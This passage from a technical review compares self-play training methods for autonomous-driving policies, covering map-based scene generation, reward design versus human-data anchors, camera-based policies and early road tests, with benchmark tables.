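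Maps and starting positions may be cheaper to collect than good human driving, but Waymo's dataset includes both, so anyone who has the starting positions of 50,000 scenes also has 125 hours of recorded driving. Using just maps and starting positions therefore lowers the cost of data collection only if the starting positions can come from another source.

### A new city without local recordings

NOMAD, the method from Wang and colleagues, creates them from a map. To prepare a policy for Singapore, the researchers first trained an imitation policy on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston. They then generated 25,600 traffic scenes on maps of Singapore, eight for each map section:

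1. Draw a traffic density for the scene and calculate the number of vehicles from the total length of the lanes.
2. Place the vehicles at random along the lanes, at least 5 metres apart and with more room at higher speeds.
3. Give each moving vehicle a speed that averages 85% of the local limit.
4. Set its goal further along the connected lanes, about nine seconds away at its starting speed.

Self-play in these scenes runs for a billion transitions. It starts from the Boston policy and also uses that policy as the anchor. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty weight is 0.08.

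| Policy tested in Singapore | Goals reached | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers, 3,200 scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Pure self-play on Singapore maps | About 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

NOMAD outperformed imitation of local drivers on both measures, though 3,200 scenes is a small dataset for imitation. Most of the improvement over the Boston policy came from staying on the road. Failed trips in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

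Switching sides of the road was a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic drove on the right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Extra self-play in Boston didn't help much either, so the policy needed practice on the local streets. In another run, adding the 3,200 recordings from Singapore to the training brought only a modest gain over NOMAD.

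NOMAD used recorded Singapore traffic to estimate the range of traffic densities. Its maps lacked speed limits, so it used the highest recorded starting speed in each section instead. Traffic sensors and road signs could provide both. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference, while large ones clearly lowered the success rate.

The success rate is also a lenient measure, because cars keep driving after a collision and can still reach their goals. The policy's speeds and accelerations became less human-like during training, with the motion score falling from about 0.51 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map contains little information about local driving customs. If drivers in the new city let each other merge differently, the policy would not learn this from NOMAD's training.

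### Rewards or recordings

The alternative to human data is to write the desired behaviour into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues call this brittle and labour-intensive, and count nine individually tuned terms in GIGAFLOW's reward. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues got good benchmark results with that reward.

A carefully written reward can also produce human-like movement. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train cars and articulated lorries for motorway traffic in entirely synthetic scenes. The reward has eight terms, including one that penalises each vehicle for departing from its own target speed. That term directly addresses the haste that Cornelisse and colleagues relied on the anchor to correct. In 512 recorded motorway scenes it had not trained on, the policy had a 96.3% success rate. Its mean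 distance from the human paths was 2.44 metres, compared with 6.57 metres for an earlier self-play method.

The same project shows how much judgement it takes to design such a reward. Several of the reward's weights change on a schedule during training, and the simulator removes any vehicle whose goal is now behind it. Unlike in GIGAFLOW, only the vehicle at fault is penalized for a collision, which Qiu and colleagues found important for stable training. Each choice suits its own setting, so a designer can't simply copy a reward that worked elsewhere.

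Rewards are most useful for things that recordings rarely contain. Thirty minutes of competent driving includes no crashes, so an anchor could not have replaced the −1 reward for colliding. A designer can also use rewards to make a policy more cautious than people are, and in GIGAFLOW can adjust that caution after training. Recordings help most with behaviour that people recognise but can't easily define, such as the yielding that Sisask and colleagues could not write into a reward. But an anchor also passes on errors in the recordings and unwanted habits.

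No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly. The June study compares 30 minutes of human driving with a reward that covers only arriving, colliding and leaving the road. It shows that a little data works much better than having neither data nor a carefully designed reward. To find out what the data adds to a good reward, researchers would have to train a policy twice in the same scenes with GIGAFLOW's full reward and a milder discount, once with the anchor and once without.

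## From exact object positions to camera images

Most of the policies discussed so far receive the exact position, size and speed of everything around them. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and if it fails to detect a cyclist, neither a better reward nor a better anchor will help.

### When an object is missing from the list

In most self-play simulators, the policy observes every nearby car, whereas on real roads a car may be hidden behind a van. A policy that has learned to speed up when it observes no cars coming will therefore also speed up at a blind corner.

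In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained on exact positions with one trained on simulated camera views. They deleted road users one at a time from 16 scenes, 88,000 deletions in all, and measured how much each deletion changed the probability of braking. Deleting a road user that was completely hidden from the cameras changed the exact-position policy's braking probability but not the camera policy's.

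The researchers then let both policies drive toward blind corners in hundreds of recorded situations. The camera policy approached slowly whether or not a car was coming. The exact-position policy accelerated at comparable corners where no car was coming. In a real vehicle, it would presumably accelerate in both cases, because it would not observe the hidden car.

Errors in perceived object positions matter most when a policy leaves little room. For example, a policy might learn to pass parked cars with 30 cm to spare, which is safe in a simulator that gives exact positions. If the perception system places a parked car half a metre farther away than it is, the vehicle will hit it.

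Simulators model only some of these errors. GIGAFLOW hides some road points from every driver. It also makes some drivers temporarily blind, but excludes their experience from the training data, so the policy only learns to cope with other drivers' blindness. GIGAFLOW adds noise to vehicle movements, but this doesn't simulate misplaced detections, because every driver still observes where the others really are. Xiaomi leaves gaps in the record of past movements, and Pal and colleagues degrade the laser scanners. Both changes affect the policy's own observations.

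### Three ways to add cameras

Three projects from June and July 2026 train policies that drive from images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher with exact positions to correct a student that drives from simulated images. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps its self-play policy and replaces part of the policy's input with a vision network. Yin and colleagues run reinforcement learning on simulated images from the start, without an exact-position policy.

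| | Rowe and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from exact positions | 25 billion transitions | 2.4 billion km | None |
| Self-play from simulated images | 150 million transitions | None | 50 billion transitions (35 million km) |
| Real camera samples used in training | 85,000 or 103,000 | 1.83 million | None |
| Training on exact positions | 24 hours on 8 processors | 96 hours on 16 processors | None |
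| Training on images | 36 hours on 8 processors, then 12 hours on 4 | 10 hours on 8 processors | On 32 processors |

### A teacher with exact positions

Rowe and colleagues' simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Training has four steps:

1. A teacher learns by self-play in 335,000 nuPlan scenes, using a reimplementation of GIGAFLOW. It receives exact positions, but only a command such as "left" or "straight" in place of a detailed route.
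2. A student network receives images from four simulated cameras and takes control of every vehicle.
3. In the situations the student reaches, the system copies the scene into a second simulator and lets the teacher drive on for four seconds. The student learns to plan the same path.
4. The researchers pair real photographs with Gigapixel's drawings of the same moments. They retrain only the student's vision part, so that a photograph leads to the same internal features and the same plan as the matching drawing.

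Steps 2 and 3 are a version of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. The teacher does the driving at first, and its share of the driving falls to zero over the first 125 million transitions. A small vision network learning from the teacher passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer transitions than one trained with reinforcement learning.

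In one example, the car starts close to the road edge and has to slow down and turn carefully to stay on the road. The self-play student does this and returns to its lane. A network of the same design trained on human recordings steers too little and drifts off the road. Human recordings contain few such recoveries, whereas a learner in self-play often gets close to the edge, where the teacher corrects it.

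Two benchmarks test this on realistic images. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets in 3D, so the camera views change as the tested car moves. Its score, called HD-Score, is

share of route completed × average over time of [no collision × on the road × (5 · time-to-collision + 2 · comfort) ÷ 7]

A car that drives flawlessly but gets stuck halfway scores 50 out of 100. NAVSIM-v2 scores short plans in two stages, first from the recorded position and then from positions shifted away from it, and multiplies the results. The table compares two versions of the DrivoR planner, one that outputs a single path and one that picks the best of 64.

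| Planner | Training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 | Recorded positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | Imitation | 20.7 | 25.5 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| Single path | Self-play | 33.2 | 29.5 | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| Best of 64 | Imitation | 35.7 | 48.3 | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| Best of 64 | Imitation with added recovery data | 38.1 | 54.7 | 84.2 | 64.6 |
| Best of 64 | Self-play | 38.5 | 50.1 | 77.8 | 63.5 |

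Self-play scored lower than imitation when starting from recorded positions but higher when starting from shifted ones, which fits the example at the road edge. However, adding simulated recoveries to the imitation data worked about as well as self-play on HUGSIM and better on NAVSIM-v2, though the recovery data had an advantage on NAVSIM-v2 because its creators selected paths that score well there. Much of imitation's weakness therefore seems to come from the lack of recoveries in its data, and self-play is one of several ways to supply them.

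Self-play did worse than imitation in HUGSIM's "Extreme" scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, with the best-of-64 version scoring 21.6 against 32.5 for imitation. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation planner often drove fast enough to escape, while the self-play planner gave way and got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the self-play planner collided at 1.95 m/s on average, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation planner.

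The project also provides evidence on whether drivers need to learn together. After behaviour cloning in Gigapixel, the single-path planner scored 18.6 on HUGSIM. Letting one student per scene drive and learn from corrections raised the score to 30.1, and letting the student control every vehicle raised it to 33.2. Most of the gain came from the student practising its own driving. The last 3.1 points may come from richer interactions, or from the extra training examples that the additional student-controlled vehicles supply.

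The student's score in Gigapixel rose throughout self-play training, while behaviour cloning levelled off at around 100 million transitions. The test used simulated images and replayed traffic. Rowe and colleagues did not vary the teacher's 25 billion transitions, so it is unclear how much a more experienced teacher would help.

Gigapixel still relies on human recordings for its starting positions and goals, and it sets each car's speed limit slightly above the highest speed in that car's recording. Its drawings also leave out debris, weather and lighting.

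### Connecting a vision network to a finished policy

Xiong and colleagues train their policy in TerraZero, Wu and colleagues' simulator, and then freeze the policy. The training run lasts 96 hours at about 3 million transitions per second, for a total of roughly a trillion, as many as in GIGAFLOW's run.

Before it chooses an action, the policy condenses the road into 64 numbers and the surrounding traffic into another 64. Many different arrangements of cars produce the same numbers. The researchers therefore train the vision network to predict these 128 numbers from a photograph instead of finding every car, and the frozen policy uses the predictions to choose an action. Most of the vision network comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and is also frozen, so only two small adapters are trained.

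The training loss has two parts:

loss = KL(original policy‖camera policy) + 0.5 × (structural loss)

The first part of the loss compares the action probabilities that the policy produces from exact positions and from the photograph. The second part compares how similar two scenes are in the original policy with how similar they are in the camera version. If two junction scenes have a similarity of 0.9 in the original and 0.5 in the camera version, that pair contributes (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and the loss averages these values over all pairs. This comparison uses only the main directions in which the numbers vary, 9 for the road and 13 for the traffic, because the rest is mostly noise. The camera policy scored 0.490 on HUGSIM with both parts, 0.319 with only the first, and 0.307 with only the second.

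| Driver | Input | HD-Score, all scenes | HD-Score, "Extreme" scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | Exact positions | 0.520 | 0.185 |
| Camera version | Images | 0.490 | 0.150 |
| ECO, the best earlier planner | Images | 0.452 | 0.255 |
| LTF, an imitation planner | Images | 0.360 | 0.098 |

In these tests, driving was a bigger problem than perception. Switching from exact object positions to camera images lowered the score by only 0.03. The original policy lost far more because it completed only 58% of its routes on average.

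These scores are not comparable with Rowe and colleagues' results. Xiong and colleagues used 88 scenes instead of 345 and redefined three parts of the score, partly because their policy chooses one action at a time and has no planned path to judge. LTF scores 36.0 out of 100 in their version and 23.7 in Rowe and colleagues' version.

Xiong and colleagues varied the number of photographs but did not test whether more self-play would help. The score was 0.461 with 60% of the photographs, 0.445 with 80% and 0.490 with all of them. The dip at 80% suggests that differences of a few hundredths, including the lead of 0.038 over ECO, may be partly chance.

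The frozen policy supplies the right answer for each scene, so the images don't have to come from good drivers. Images collected by choosing actions at random in HUGSIM worked about as well. But the policy learned from boxes, so it cannot use brake lights or hand signals. Its simulator also did not fully support junctions with traffic lights.

### Learning from images alone

A teacher with exact positions can pass on decisions that make no sense from the student's point of view. Suppose a car is hidden behind a blind corner 10% of the time. The teacher brakes with probability 0.9 when the car is there and 0.05 when it is not. The student receives the same image in both cases, so it can do no better than match the average:

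0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

It therefore brakes 13.5% of the time, although a careful driver with the same view would always slow down. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, and Xiong and colleagues' method has it too.

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by never giving their policy, Alberti, information about hidden objects. Their simulator, Pictura, renders four 96 × 54 pixel camera images for every driver at every step, with walls and parked cars blocking the view. Rendering takes about 10% of the training time, which makes it practical to run ordinary PPO on the images.

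They compared Alberti with two exact-position policies that had the same amount of training. One received the full data. The other, called "reduced" in the table, did not receive other cars' speeds or its own position and angle in the lane.

| Test | Measure | Exact positions | Exact positions, reduced | Alberti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA maps | At-fault collisions | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| CARLA maps | Off-road | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
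| CARLA maps | Red-light violations | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| CARLA maps | Distance per infraction | 33.5 km | 27.0 km | 11.6 km |
| Waymo streets | At-fault collisions | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Waymo streets | Off-road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Waymo streets | Goals reached | 72% | 59% | 86% |

On the training maps, Alberti's main weakness was red lights, probably because a distant light covers only a few pixels. On Waymo's streets, which were new to all three policies, Alberti did best on every measure. Yin and colleagues suggest that Pictura draws both sets of streets in the same style, so Alberti's images change little, while the exact distances and speeds change a lot.

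Policies trained on exact positions can still transfer well. GIGAFLOW's policy left the road in only 0.43% of its Waymax tests, which also used new streets. The Waymo test poses no new visual problem, since Alberti never receives a photograph. Copies of the tested policy drive the other cars in that test.

All five of the paper's driving measures improved overall during the 50 billion transitions of self-play, with no clear sign of levelling off. Larger images also increased the number of goals reached and the distance between infractions, but training at 384 × 216 pixels was about five times slower.

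Alberti has no memory, so it judges each situation from the current images alone. In one test, it became more likely to brake as a pedestrian came into view, then stopped responding once the pedestrian disappeared behind a vehicle, whereas a person would remember the pedestrian was there. Yin and colleagues leave the move to real photographs for later work and suggest methods like Rowe and colleagues' for it.

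### Tests on real roads

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to report distance, interventions or collisions for a large-scale self-play policy driving on public roads. The clearest sign that such a policy has driven there is Xiaomi's video of DriveRL's self-play version, which gives no failure rate.

Other companies train with self-play but don't publish road results for it. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes Artificial Community Intelligence, which trains a driving policy among simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads. The system simulates the output of the sensors instead of camera images, so it leaves perception to other software. On an earnings call later that month, Mobileye called this the first use of the technique in a product. However, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*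 (Schwiger, 2026) described the technology as still in development. On its second-quarter call, Mobileye still listed the launches of its more advanced driving systems as upcoming.

Self-play may already influence trucks on public roads. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how simulated drivers create difficult situations for training its truck software, such as when 60% of them try to change lanes at once. The software also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving, and a separate safety layer checks its planned paths for collisions. In August, PlusAI (2026) reported a commercial fleet trial on the I-35 motorway in Texas and expected to complete its safety case in 2027. Even good results from that trial would be weak evidence for self-play, because the trucks also depend on the human data and the safety layer.

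University teams may be more likely to publish such a test. Sisask and colleagues still plan to put their policy in a car in Tartu, and training now needs less hardware. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source system, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, that matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark results and trains on one graphics processor instead of eight.
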